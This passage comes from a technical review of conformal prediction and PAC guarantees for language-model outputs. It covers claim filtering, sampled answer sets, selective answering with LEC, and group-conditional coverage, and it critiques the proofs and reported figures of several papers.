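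Since both methods give a PAC guarantee at the same α and δ, the saving comes from how the sets are constructed and from the wider definition of a correct program. The main comparison does not separate these two causes, but the second clearly matters, because RisCoSet removed more code with one extra program per calibration task than with 20. Most of the benefit came from the first five extra programs.

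Even so, little code may remain. At α = 0.1 on MBPP, RisCoSet with fixed-sequence testing removed 82.3% of the nodes and covered 92.1% of the tasks. The more conservative Bonferroni correction raised coverage to 94.7%, further above the 90% target, but removed 87.9% of the nodes.

Part of the remaining caution is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues multiply each binomial p-value by e, about 2.72, a factor that comes from an inequality for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. Their losses are always 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so their proof works without the factor. With 250 calibration tasks, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a single test allows up to 16 misses with the factor and 18 without it.

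Allowing two or more holes also led to more removal than allowing one. At a fixed threshold, an extra hole can only reduce the number of nodes removed, but if the smaller holes miss the errors, calibration produces a more cautious threshold, which increases removal. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when a model's probabilities are unreliable, because the method then scatters small holes across the program and leaves the faulty part in place.

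Running every test suite can take a lot of computation, so they also propose accepting a program without testing it if the model is confident enough in it. They state that if at most a share η of the accepted labels are wrong, the permitted miss rate rises from α to α + η(1−α), which is 19% when α and η are both 0.1. On MBPP, this avoided 29.4% of the test runs, and coverage was 82.9%, above the 81% target. The partial programs lost only 50.6% of their nodes, but this is partly because calibration now counted some wrong programs as correct. The proof also assumes that each correct program falls into the set independently of the others, which is implausible when all of them have to complete the same partial program.

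Other researchers have applied the same idea to labels arranged in a hierarchy, under the name conformal structured prediction.

### Answers with doubtful claims removed

For ordinary text, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) associates each answer with the set of all statements that imply it. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the truth. For example, Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, which implies that he was born in Kentucky. The answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is therefore correct, but "Lincoln was born in Idaho" is not.

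Their method makes an answer less specific by deleting claims:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence rating, with higher values for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. It removes every claim with a confidence at or below a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into continuous text.

To set the threshold, people check every claim in the model's answers to n calibration questions. The score of an answer is the confidence of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none. The filter removes all the false claims exactly when this score is at or below the threshold. The threshold can therefore be set as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and the ranking proof gives

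Pr[ every remaining claim is correct ] ≥ 1 − α.

This is a marginal guarantee about whole answers, which is much more demanding than one about individual claims. If each of ten claims had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole answer would be correct only about 60% of the time.

In the table's invented example, a model has written five claims about Marie Curie. The fourth is false because she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps.

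| Claim | Confidence | Correct? | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist. | 0.98 | Yes | kept | kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes. | 0.93 | Yes | kept | kept |
| She was born in Warsaw. | 0.85 | Yes | kept | kept |
| She died in Paris. | 0.72 | No | kept | removed |
| She named polonium after Poland. | 0.64 | Yes | removed | removed |

The looser threshold removes a true claim and keeps the false one, so the answer is still a miss. The stricter threshold removes both, leaving three correct claims. Any threshold from 0.72 upwards would have worked for this answer, but for a new question the thresholds that work are unknown. A threshold of 0.95 would leave only the first claim, which is correct but of little use.

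A marginal rule and a PAC rule could give different thresholds from the same data. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the marginal rule might give a threshold of 0.70, which leaves a false claim in nine of the calibration answers. The PAC rule with δ = 0.05 would allow at most four such answers and might give a threshold of 0.80.

### Results for claim filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method with an early version of GPT-4 on biographies, search-engine questions and mathematics problems. They annotated 50 answers from each dataset by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. The best way to rate confidence in a claim was to draw five more answers to the same question and count how many supported it.

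Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For the search questions, filtering raised factuality by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a relaxed target, which required only a stated fraction of the remaining claims to be correct, but the benefit was small.

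Mohri and Hashimoto tested the guarantee by randomly splitting each dataset into equal calibration and test sets 1,000 times. Average factuality was close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. With 25 calibration and 25 test questions, the standard deviation expected under the beta-binomial distribution is 10.8 points for an 80% target and 7.3 points for a 90% target. Chance differences between calibration sets and the small size of the test sets are therefore enough to explain the spread. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge the risk of an unlucky calibration set. They also note that factuality can differ between types of question, a problem that Cherian, Gibbs and Candès later addressed with conditional guarantees.

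The proof assumes that the final rewriting step neither adds nor removes claims. A language model does this step and could make either mistake, so the guarantee is more reliable for the list of remaining claims than for the text the user reads.

### A PAC guarantee for the remaining claims

Quach and colleagues had already proposed a similar filter with a PAC guarantee, as an addition to their sampled sets. They split every answer in the set into sentences and keep the sentences with a confidence at or above a threshold. Their guarantee is

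Pr{ Pr[ every remaining sentence is correct | D ] ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the calibration set. They calibrate the threshold with Learn then Test and, among the values that pass, choose the one that keeps the most sentences.

Both filters can have either guarantee, because raising the threshold only removes claims or sentences. Mohri and Hashimoto could get a PAC guarantee by switching to the binomial rule. With 50 calibration questions, an 80% target and δ = 0.05, that rule would allow five answers with a remaining false claim, while the marginal rule would allow nine.

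Filtering is harder in Quach and colleagues' method because the filter takes sentences from up to 20 sampled answers, and a single wrong sentence among those it keeps counts as a miss. Calibration always uses all 20 answers, even if the deployed system would stop sampling earlier. This makes the threshold more conservative but keeps the filter valid for any smaller set. Quach and colleagues add the two error probabilities to show that the guarantees for the set and for its sentences hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−2δ.

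They tested the filter on the X-ray reports and news summaries from their main experiments. A classifier that judged each sentence separately kept more sentences than a baseline that rated them at random. They counted a sentence as correct if its ROUGE-L word overlap with some reference sentence was at least 0.4. "The heart is mildly enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" have an overlap of 0.8, so either would count as correct if the other were the reference, even though they contradict each other. The PAC guarantee is statistically stronger than Mohri and Hashimoto's, but this loose matching makes it weaker evidence that the text is true.

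### Selecting whole answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting claims can leave gaps. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biographies, an athlete succeeds "despite his condition", but the filter has removed the sentence that named the condition. In a mathematics example, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed that step, which left a correct but unfinished calculation.

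The problem is worse when later claims depend on earlier ones. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that the original method requires only that the truth imply each remaining claim on its own. A step in a proof can meet this requirement even if the filter has deleted the steps that justified it. Their alternative accounts for dependencies between claims when filtering.

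In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) draw several complete answers, reject those with low confidence and return one of the rest unedited instead of deleting claims. They calculate an answer's confidence by multiplying the ratings of its claims, where each claim is rated assuming the earlier ones are correct. With the ratings in the table, the five-claim answer about Marie Curie would have a confidence of 0.36, and an answer with only the first three claims would have 0.77.

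The system can also abstain, which always counts as correct. In the main experiments, abstention has a weight of 0.1 and each of 20 sampled answers has a weight of 0.045. The system rejects the answers below the threshold, then chooses at random among the remaining options in proportion to their weights. It abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 36% of the time if four pass, and always if none pass.

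Calibration uses the probability that the system would return an answer with a false claim. This probability can rise as the threshold tightens. Suppose four answers pass and one contains a false claim. The system returns that answer with probability 0.045/0.28, or 16%. If a higher threshold rejects two correct answers, the probability rises to 0.045/0.19, or 24%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore apply conformal risk control with its original remedy for non-monotone losses, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

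The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability of returning an answer with a false claim is at most α when averaged over the calibration questions, the new question, the sampled answers and the final random choice. It holds exactly for a system that chooses from a fixed number of samples in this way. If the system instead draws from the model's full distribution of answers above the threshold, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of samples per calibration question grows.

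Emmenegger and colleagues examined this second case by drawing up to 50 times for each question until the system accepted an answer or abstained. They pessimistically assumed that every question still unresolved would receive a false answer. Factuality stayed on target with abstention weights of 0.1 and 0.2 but fell short of high targets when the weight was close to zero.

They rejected fixed-sequence testing partly because it would need new samples for every threshold. But their adjusted losses lie between 0 and 1 and never increase with the threshold, so if the questions are independent, the method of Bates and colleagues could use the same samples to give a PAC guarantee for the fixed-sample system.

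In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 682 biographies and solved 500 mathematics problems, and GPT-4o rated the claims. Both the new method and Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, used without its rewriting step, met their factuality targets. In mathematics, the filter left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. When the new method answered, its solutions were more likely to be complete at higher targets.

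The results for biographies were less clear. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the unedited biographies higher than the filtered ones, mainly for completeness and helpfulness. However, a slightly smaller share of the unedited biographies were entirely free of false claims, because the new method's factuality came more from abstentions. When the average included abstentions, the filter scored higher because GPT-5.4 rated heavily cut biographies above abstentions.

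## What a PAC guarantee costs in set size and withheld answers

For the same permitted miss rate, a PAC guarantee requires a stricter threshold than a marginal one, so a system that returns sets makes them larger, and a system that gives single answers withholds more of them. With 100 calibration questions, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the marginal threshold is the 91st smallest calibration score and the PAC threshold is the 96th. How much the sets grow depends on how many candidate answers score between those two scores.

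### How a higher threshold enlarges the set

Suppose an answer's score is one minus the model's probability for it. If the 91st smallest calibration score is 0.90 and the 96th is 0.95, the marginal rule returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.10, and the PAC rule returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.05.

Suppose the model answers two questions about dates. On the easy one, it gives one year a probability of 0.70, another 0.24, and no other year more than 0.02. Both rules return the same two years, so the PAC guarantee doesn't make the set larger. On the hard one, the model gives two years 0.12 each and eleven years 0.06 each, and spreads the remaining 0.10 thinly over the others. The marginal rule returns only the first two years, while the PAC rule returns all 13.

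The average growth follows from a simple count. If every question has exactly one correct answer, each correct candidate that the higher threshold lets in covers one more question. Therefore

average number of added candidates = extra coverage / share of added candidates that are correct.

In this setting, the extra coverage averages about five percentage points regardless of the model. The average set grows by 0.75 answers if one in 15 added candidates is correct, and by 50 answers if one in 1,000 is correct.

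Language models can have very flat tails when they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured this for Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. On average, the ten most likely tokens held 84.7% of the probability of the top 1,000, and the 100 most likely held 96.2%. If these probabilities were accurate, a system that returned a fixed number of tokens would need about eight more for each extra percentage point of coverage between ranks 10 and 100, and more than 200 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

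### Both guarantees on the same questions

*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) applied both guarantees to the same tasks. Its sets have a simple, easy-to-read form, such as a few broad categories or a few ranges of years. For a question whose answer is a year, the system finds the smallest set of at most m ranges whose years have a total probability of at least τ. A higher τ is more cautious.

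The sets are not nested, because the best two ranges at one value of τ need not lie inside the best two at a higher value. Zhang and colleagues therefore start at the most cautious value, move down a fixed list, and keep the last value before the first failed test. With n calibration questions, the two tests are:

- Marginal: the number of misses is at most (n+1)α.
- PAC: the number of misses is within the limit that the binomial rule sets for α and δ.

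The PAC version is fixed-sequence testing with binomial p-values, so it is valid even if the sets are not nested. The marginal test, as printed, allows one miss too many. Split conformal prediction requires the number of misses plus one to be at most (n+1)α, where n is the number of calibration questions. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the printed test allows ten misses instead of nine. For an ordinary nested threshold with distinct scores, marginal coverage is then 90/101, or 89.1%. With nine calibration questions, the test allows one miss instead of none, and coverage falls to 80%.

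The proof doesn't resolve this, since it only cites Learn then Test, which gives PAC guarantees. The slip would be hard to see in the experiments, because with 200 calibration questions it lowers coverage by half a percentage point.

The year questions were 262 items from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, with answers between 1970 and 2020. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct assigned a probability to each of the 51 years, and its top choice was correct only about a third of the time. The experiments varied α from 0.05 to 0.2, δ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of ranges from one to eight, and each was repeated five times.

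They report average set sizes only as curves. Sets shrank as α, δ or the number of ranges the system could use increased, but δ had much less effect than the other two, which the binomial rule explains. The table shows how many misses are permitted with 200 calibration questions, the number they used in several other tasks. The last column gives the mean coverage that an ordinary single threshold would have.

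| α | δ | Permitted misses | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 7 | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14 | 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 26 | 86.6% |

Making δ a hundred times smaller raises mean coverage by 3.5 points, while lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 raises it by 11.4 points. The marginal rule at α = 0.1 would allow 19 misses and give a mean coverage of 90.0%.

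The form of the set can affect its size more than either setting does. One question asked when 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the correct answer was 1979. At α = 0.1, a single range had to cover the 41 years from 1979 to 2019. With four ranges, the set contained eight years: 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015 to 2019. Tightening α to 0.05 added one year. Loosening it to 0.2 left five years, which did not include 1979.

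In the five runs, average coverage under the marginal guarantee was close to the target, and coverage under the PAC guarantee was above it in almost all cases. This is weak evidence for a δ of 0.01, because five independent runs would all succeed 59% of the time even if the true chance of an unlucky calibration were 10%.

### Answers withheld under three rules

In selective answering, the system declines to answer when its uncertainty is above a threshold. Risk is the share of wrong answers among those it gives. The drawback of declining is that the system also withholds some correct answers. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule that aims to control risk on average with two rules based on confidence bounds.

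LEC, short for linear expectation constraints, chooses the highest threshold at which the calibration data satisfy

(number of wrong accepted answers) + 1 ≤ α · (number of accepted answers).

The other two rules compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, one with the Clopper–Pearson formula and one with Hoeffding's inequality. They then choose the highest threshold at which the bound is at most α. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.05 for both. The next table shows what each rule requires at a single threshold when α is also 0.05.

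| Rule | Errors permitted among 2,000 accepted answers | Fewest accepted answers if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LEC | 99 | 20 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83 | 59 |
| Hoeffding | 45 | 600 |

They tested the rules on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, counting an answer as correct if its similarity in meaning to the reference was at least 0.6. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. The table shows the average share of the model's correct answers that each rule let through.

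| Model | Error limit α | LEC | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 27.1% | 23.8% | no threshold |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 71.9% | 62.4% | no threshold |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.0% |

The Clopper–Pearson rule withheld almost no extra answers when the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question within the limit. For Qwen2.5-14B at a 5% limit, however, the share of correct answers that it let through was 9.5 percentage points lower than with LEC.

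That is a large loss for 16 fewer permitted errors in 2,000, and the uncertainty score probably contributes to it. For each question, the system drew ten more answers, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero when all ten agree. Ten answers can produce only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the score takes at most 42 values. Many questions share a score, so a slightly stricter rule can force the system to withhold its answers to all of them at once. A flat tail has a similar effect on a prediction set.

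### Whether LEC's proof covers the chosen threshold

Wang and colleagues state a marginal guarantee that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. To prove it, they give each question a value of 1−α if the system accepts a wrong answer, −α if it accepts a correct one, and 0 if it declines to answer. The guarantee holds if the expected value for a new question is at most zero.

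The LEC paper cites the proof of conformal risk control, which needs a monotone loss. Withholding a correct answer raises LEC's total and withholding a wrong one lowers it, so its values are not monotone. Angelopoulos divides the conformal risk control proof into two parts: monotonicity makes the selected setting stable, and stability controls the risk. LEC lacks monotonicity, and the paper gives no other argument that the selected setting is stable.

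The printed proof treats the new question as interchangeable with the calibration questions even after LEC has used those questions to choose the threshold. That would be valid if the threshold were fixed in advance. But LEC chooses a threshold because few of the calibration answers below it are wrong, and the new question plays no part in that choice. The calibration answers below the threshold will therefore tend to be wrong less often than new answers below it.

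The theorem can fail. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions, the limit on the error rate among accepted answers is 5%, and the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness. At every threshold, 10% of accepted answers are wrong, so the system should always decline. But the 20 calibration answers with the lowest uncertainty are all correct with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. LEC therefore finds a threshold that meets its criterion in at least 12% of calibrations, and each answer the resulting system accepts has a 10% chance of being wrong. Collecting more calibration questions lowers neither percentage.

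Real uncertainty scores are more informative, and with thousands of accepted answers the effect of selection is usually small. Average error rates in the experiments stayed below their limits, which supports LEC as a practical rule, but the guarantee needs a different proof or a correction. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also objects that meeting the condition on calibration data does not justify risk control when the same data are used to select the threshold. It adds a safety reserve to compensate for the instability of the selected threshold.

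Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give another method for finite-sample control. They use exchangeable data to construct an e-value for each new question, a non-negative number whose product with the unknown risk has an expected value of at most 1. If the system accepts an answer only when its e-value is at least 1/α, then α times the e-value is at least 1 for every accepted answer, so the expected risk from accepted answers is at most α. This particular rule limits accepted errors as a share of all questions, which is easier than limiting their share among accepted answers.

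The confidence-bound rules in the comparison have a similar weakness. Each bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the published algorithm tests every calibration score as a possible threshold and keeps the highest that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. Suppose the score is again uninformative and the model's error rate is just above 5%. With 4,000 calibration questions, the Clopper–Pearson rule has about a 9% chance of passing at least one of two thresholds, one that accepts 59 answers and one that accepts all 4,000. That already exceeds δ, which is 5%, and testing more thresholds raises the chance further.

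The experiment therefore probably understates how many answers a developer must withhold to get a valid PAC guarantee. With at most 42 possible scores, the developer could list the thresholds in advance and apply a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the limit for 2,000 accepted answers from 83 errors to about 71. Fixed-sequence testing in a good order could avoid much of this reduction.

### Whether confidence bounds are too conservative

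A 95% upper confidence bound should exceed the true error rate for at least 95% of calibration sets. A bound that matched the true rate on average would be too low about half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that confidence bounds are too conservative for selective answering because even the exact Clopper–Pearson bound lies above the error rate on test questions at almost every threshold. A valid bound would usually lie above the error rate too, so this result doesn't show that the bounds are too conservative.

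LEC's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, illustrate the difference. With a 5% limit, its average error rate for OpenChat-3.5 was 4.97%. If each half of the data contained about 2,500 accepted answers, the measured error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across splits, and roughly 48% of splits would exceed the limit even though the average is just below it. Ordinary split conformal prediction also has a nearly even chance of falling short of its coverage target.

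The criticism does apply to the looser Hoeffding bound. For Qwen2.5-3B at a 10% limit, switching from LEC to Clopper–Pearson reduced correct answers by 7.8 points, and switching from Clopper–Pearson to Hoeffding reduced them by another 13.4. An operator can avoid the second reduction by using Clopper–Pearson, without giving up any confidence.

### What repeated splits can verify

A counting argument shows that, for prediction sets with a single threshold, measured coverage over repeated splits follows the beta-binomial distribution. Suppose a developer calibrates on n questions, sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score and tests on m more questions. If the questions are exchangeable and all n+m scores are distinct, every arrangement of calibration and test questions ranked by score is equally likely.

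For the system to cover exactly h test questions, h of them must score below the threshold, together with k−1 calibration questions. The other m−h test questions and n−k calibration questions must score above it. Counting the arrangements gives

Pr[ h covered ] = (h+k−1 choose h) · (m−h+n−k choose m−h) / (n+m choose m).

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) contains a proof that this formula holds under exchangeability alone, for any model and any data. With p = k/(n+1), the standard deviation of measured coverage is

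√( p(1−p) · (n+m+1) / (m(n+2)) ).

With 100 calibration and 100 test questions, the standard deviation is the 4.2 points mentioned earlier, so 84% coverage on a single split is not unusual under the ordinary 90% rule. Increasing the test set to 1,000 questions reduces the standard deviation only to 3.1 points, because most of the remaining variation comes from the calibration set.

Averaging over 500 splits removes most of this noise. The mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to reveal a programming error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing the average coverage with a simulation from this distribution, since a poor match probably means the implementation has a bug.

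The check is useful for the results of Kotla and Kotla, who calibrated on 3,000 questions with a 90% target and tested on 2,000. With those sizes, measured coverage should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. When they sharpened the model's probabilities with a temperature of 0.1, measured coverage fell to 76.4%, about 15 standard deviations below the target. Sharpening changes the score, but any fixed score should still give at least 90% coverage on average after recalibration. The shortfall is too large to be chance, so the threshold calculation or the data handling was probably wrong.

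But a good match across repeated splits can verify only the code, not the coverage that users will get. If the scores are distinct, shuffling a fixed benchmark 500 times gives 500 independent draws from a distribution that the developer could have worked out beforehand. The match would be just as good if the benchmark were nothing like the questions users ask, or if the model had memorised every answer in it.

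Test noise can make a valid PAC rule look faulty. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the binomial rule leaves a 4.9% chance that realised coverage is below 90%. If the test half also has 1,000 questions, measured coverage is below 90% in about 11% of splits. A researcher who compared that figure with δ would wrongly reject the rule. The right comparison is with the beta-binomial probability, the basis of Hulsman's proposed correction for test noise.

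The error rate among accepted answers in LEC has no such universal distribution, because it depends on how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. LEC's 500 splits therefore provide information about the models and datasets.

### What a better score saves

A developer can also make sets smaller by improving the score, without changing the guarantee. Park and Kim (2023) did this for sets of possible next tokens in *PAC Neural Prediction Set Learning*. The usual method applies one probability cut-off to every token in an answer. They instead trained a small neural network to predict the cut-off from the preceding text, then used the binomial rule to shift all the cut-offs up or down together. Dividing each token's probability by its predicted cut-off gives an ordinary score with a single threshold, so the PAC guarantee still applies as long as the network is trained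 and the threshold is chosen on separate data.

The experiments covered six models, now very old, and four types of dataset, with a permitted miss rate of 1%, δ = 0.00001 and 50,000 calibration examples. Both methods kept the error below 1%. The table shows the average set size as a share of the model's vocabulary.

| Model | Single cut-off | Learned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.0% | 22.2% |
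| GPT-2 Medium | 15.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 30.0% | 19.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 90.6% | 45.7% |
| Average | 43.8% | 27.5% |

Park and Kim's own figures show that their new sets were 37% smaller on average than the old ones. They state 63% smaller, but 63% is the new size as a share of the old. Sets became much smaller for the two models where a single cut-off had admitted nearly the whole vocabulary, but grew for all three GPT-2 models. The new sets were still far too large for anyone to read, though the number of alternatives can indicate which parts of an answer are uncertain.

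Training the network used half of the calibration examples, which made the PAC rule slightly stricter. At these settings, the binomial rule permits about 407 misses in 50,000 examples (0.81%) and about 185 in 25,000 (0.74%). The learned cut-offs had to make up for this difference before they could provide any net benefit.

Kotla and Kotla reduced set size more with a simpler change. Using separate validation data, they removed about 200,000 tokens that were unusable as text or that the model never considered likely. The average set fell from 847 tokens to 142, with measured coverage of 90.8%. They also report sets of 4.3 tokens after adding the temperature setting, but they chose that setting on the calibration data, and the coverage of 76.4% casts doubt on the calculation. With their 3,000 calibration questions, switching from a marginal to a PAC guarantee at δ = 0.05 would raise mean coverage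 by only about 0.9 percentage points.

In selective answering, a stronger model has a similar effect to a better score. Wang and colleagues extended LEC to two models, where the second receives the questions on which the first is too uncertain. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% error limit, Qwen2.5-3B alone gave 965 correct answers on average, Llama-3.1-8B alone gave 1,579, and the pair gave 1,610. Almost all of the pair's gain over Qwen2.5-3B therefore came from using the stronger model.

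## Hard prompts and changed conditions, which neither guarantee covers

The larger answer sets that come with a PAC guarantee protect against a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. They do not protect users whose questions are harder than average, and they offer little protection if conditions change after calibration.

### How an average hides the hard questions

Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and a system covers 98% of the easy questions but only 58% of the hard ones. Its overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. Out of 1,000 questions, it misses 16 of the 800 easy ones and 84 of the 200 hard ones.

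This system meets a 90% target under either guarantee, because both average coverage over new questions. Lowering δ to 0.001 would give more confidence in the overall figure but would not reveal the gap in coverage between easy and hard questions. A developer can find that gap only by grouping test questions by difficulty and measuring coverage in each group.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every question

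Vovk proved in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in a separate paper, that no method can guarantee input-conditional coverage for every distribution of the data from a finite calibration set, unless its sets are too large to be useful. For a four-option exam and a 90% target, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take one question and a wrong option, say D. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that D is correct for this question and a few near-copies of it.
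2. If these questions are rare enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain none of them. With 1,000 calibration questions and a group that makes up one question in a million, the chance of this is 99.9%. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds.
3. In the second world, the set for these questions must contain D with probability at least 90%. Since the method can't tell the worlds apart, it must include D almost as often in the real one.
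4. The same holds for every other option, so the average set for this question must contain about 3.6 of the four options.

The argument holds only if each question is rare. If users ask one question so often that it appears many times in the calibration data, a developer can calibrate on those appearances alone. The second world must also be possible. A developer who assumes that similar questions have similar scores rules that world out and can get an approximate guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true.

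### Coverage for chosen groups

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, aim for coverage within groups that the developer chooses in advance. They build on an earlier method of their own, which starts from another way of writing input-conditional coverage. Let Z be 1 if the system covers the question X and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1−α for essentially every question when

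E[ f(X) · (Z − (1−α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

If f is always 1, the equation describes marginal coverage. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, it describes coverage of medical questions. The method satisfies the equation for a limited family of functions, such as one for each group. The groups may overlap.

It does this with quantile regression, which fits a threshold that varies with features of the question. With α = 0.1, the regression penalizes a calibration score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the best fit leaves about a tenth of the scores above. If the features include an indicator for each group, about a tenth of the scores in every group lie above the threshold. The regression also includes the new question, with a trial value in place of its unknown score. The new question's final threshold is the largest trial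 value that does not exceed the threshold the regression fits for that question using that value. Since the regression treats all n+1 questions alike, exchangeability gives the coverage guarantee, much as in the ranking proof.

Cherian and colleagues applied this to claim filtering. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and grouped the people by views of their Wikipedia pages in one month, from over a million (8.7% of the people) to fewer than 100 (1.5%). The filter could leave up to three false claims in a biography, because the confidence ratings were too weak for a stricter target to be useful. Coverage varied with the person's popularity when the filter used a single threshold, but was accurate for all the groups when each had its own. With group thresholds, the filter also kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

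This guarantee is marginal over calibration sets. With 5,890 calibration biographies, the least-viewed group has only about 90, so at a 90% target its realised coverage would have a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Duchi's high-probability bound for groups helps little here because, ignoring constants, it allows an excess miss rate of about 22 percentage points for a group this small.

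Higher coverage for hard questions also means deleting more text. On medical questions with a promised level of 90%, the filter kept 24% of claims when it used a standard confidence rating and 39% when it used one that Cherian and colleagues had trained for the purpose. They therefore also let the promised level vary between questions, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and the levels ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% level removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% level kept nearly all of it. Among answers given a level between 70% and 80%, the method guarantees that 70% to 80% meet the factuality target. Users can see which answers are less reliable, but varying the level doesn't make those answers more accurate.

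### Conditional Factuality Control

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use the same regression for sets of sampled answers. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, works as follows:

1. Draw several answers to each calibration question and have a separate verifier model score them, with lower scores for better answers.
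2. Record the best score among the correct answers. Any threshold at or above this score covers the question.
3. Fit these scores to features of the prompt, such as the average verifier score of its sampled answers, which serves as a measure of difficulty.
4. For a new question, compute the threshold from its features and keep every sampled answer that scores at or below it.

The method loosens the threshold for hard prompts and tightens it for easy ones. The table compares its PAC variant with two baselines, one that uses a single threshold for all questions and one that returns the same number of answers to each. The tasks are simulated questions, TriviaQA, grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and image captions (Flickr8k).

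| Task and target | Rule | Overall coverage | Worst-group coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 90% | Fixed number | 90.6% | 58.2% | 16.00 |
| | Single threshold | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.71 |
| | PAC variant | 90.8% | 89.1% | 15.87 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | Fixed number | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 |
| | Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| | PAC variant | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |
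| GSM8K, 95% | Fixed number | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| | Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | PAC variant | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| Flickr8k, 97% | Fixed number | 96.4% | 93.2% | 1.00 |
| | Single threshold | 95.6% | 85.2% | 1.84 |
| | PAC variant | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.42 |

In the simulation, the single threshold left a gap much like the one in the 80/20 example. Thresholds that varied with difficulty nearly closed it. They also made the sets slightly smaller overall, because the sets for easy prompts shrank by more than the sets for hard prompts grew.

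The benefit was less clear on real tasks. On GSM8K, returning a single answer per question covered 96.4% of questions overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The PAC variant raised the worst group's coverage by 2.3 points, but it returned an average of 4.59 of the five sampled answers. Ye and colleagues also report a version that discards every answer drawn after the best-scoring one. Its sets were smaller, averaging 2.35 answers on GSM8K, but on TriviaQA it covered only 76.2% of questions against a target of 80%, so some of the discarded answers must have been correct.

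On TriviaQA, coverage in the PAC variant's worst group was 76.3%, also below 80%. A learned threshold without the conformal correction reached the same figure, which suggests that sampling produced no correct answer to the remaining hard questions.

The PAC variant's worst-group coverage depends heavily on the choice of features. At a 70% target on TriviaQA, it was 69.2% with the chosen features but 53.2% with a simpler feature based on how much the sampled answers disagreed. But the comparison favours the chosen features, because they define the same two groups that Ye and colleagues used to measure worst-group coverage. Neither result shows how well the method covers groups that its features do not capture.

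### What the PAC variant certifies

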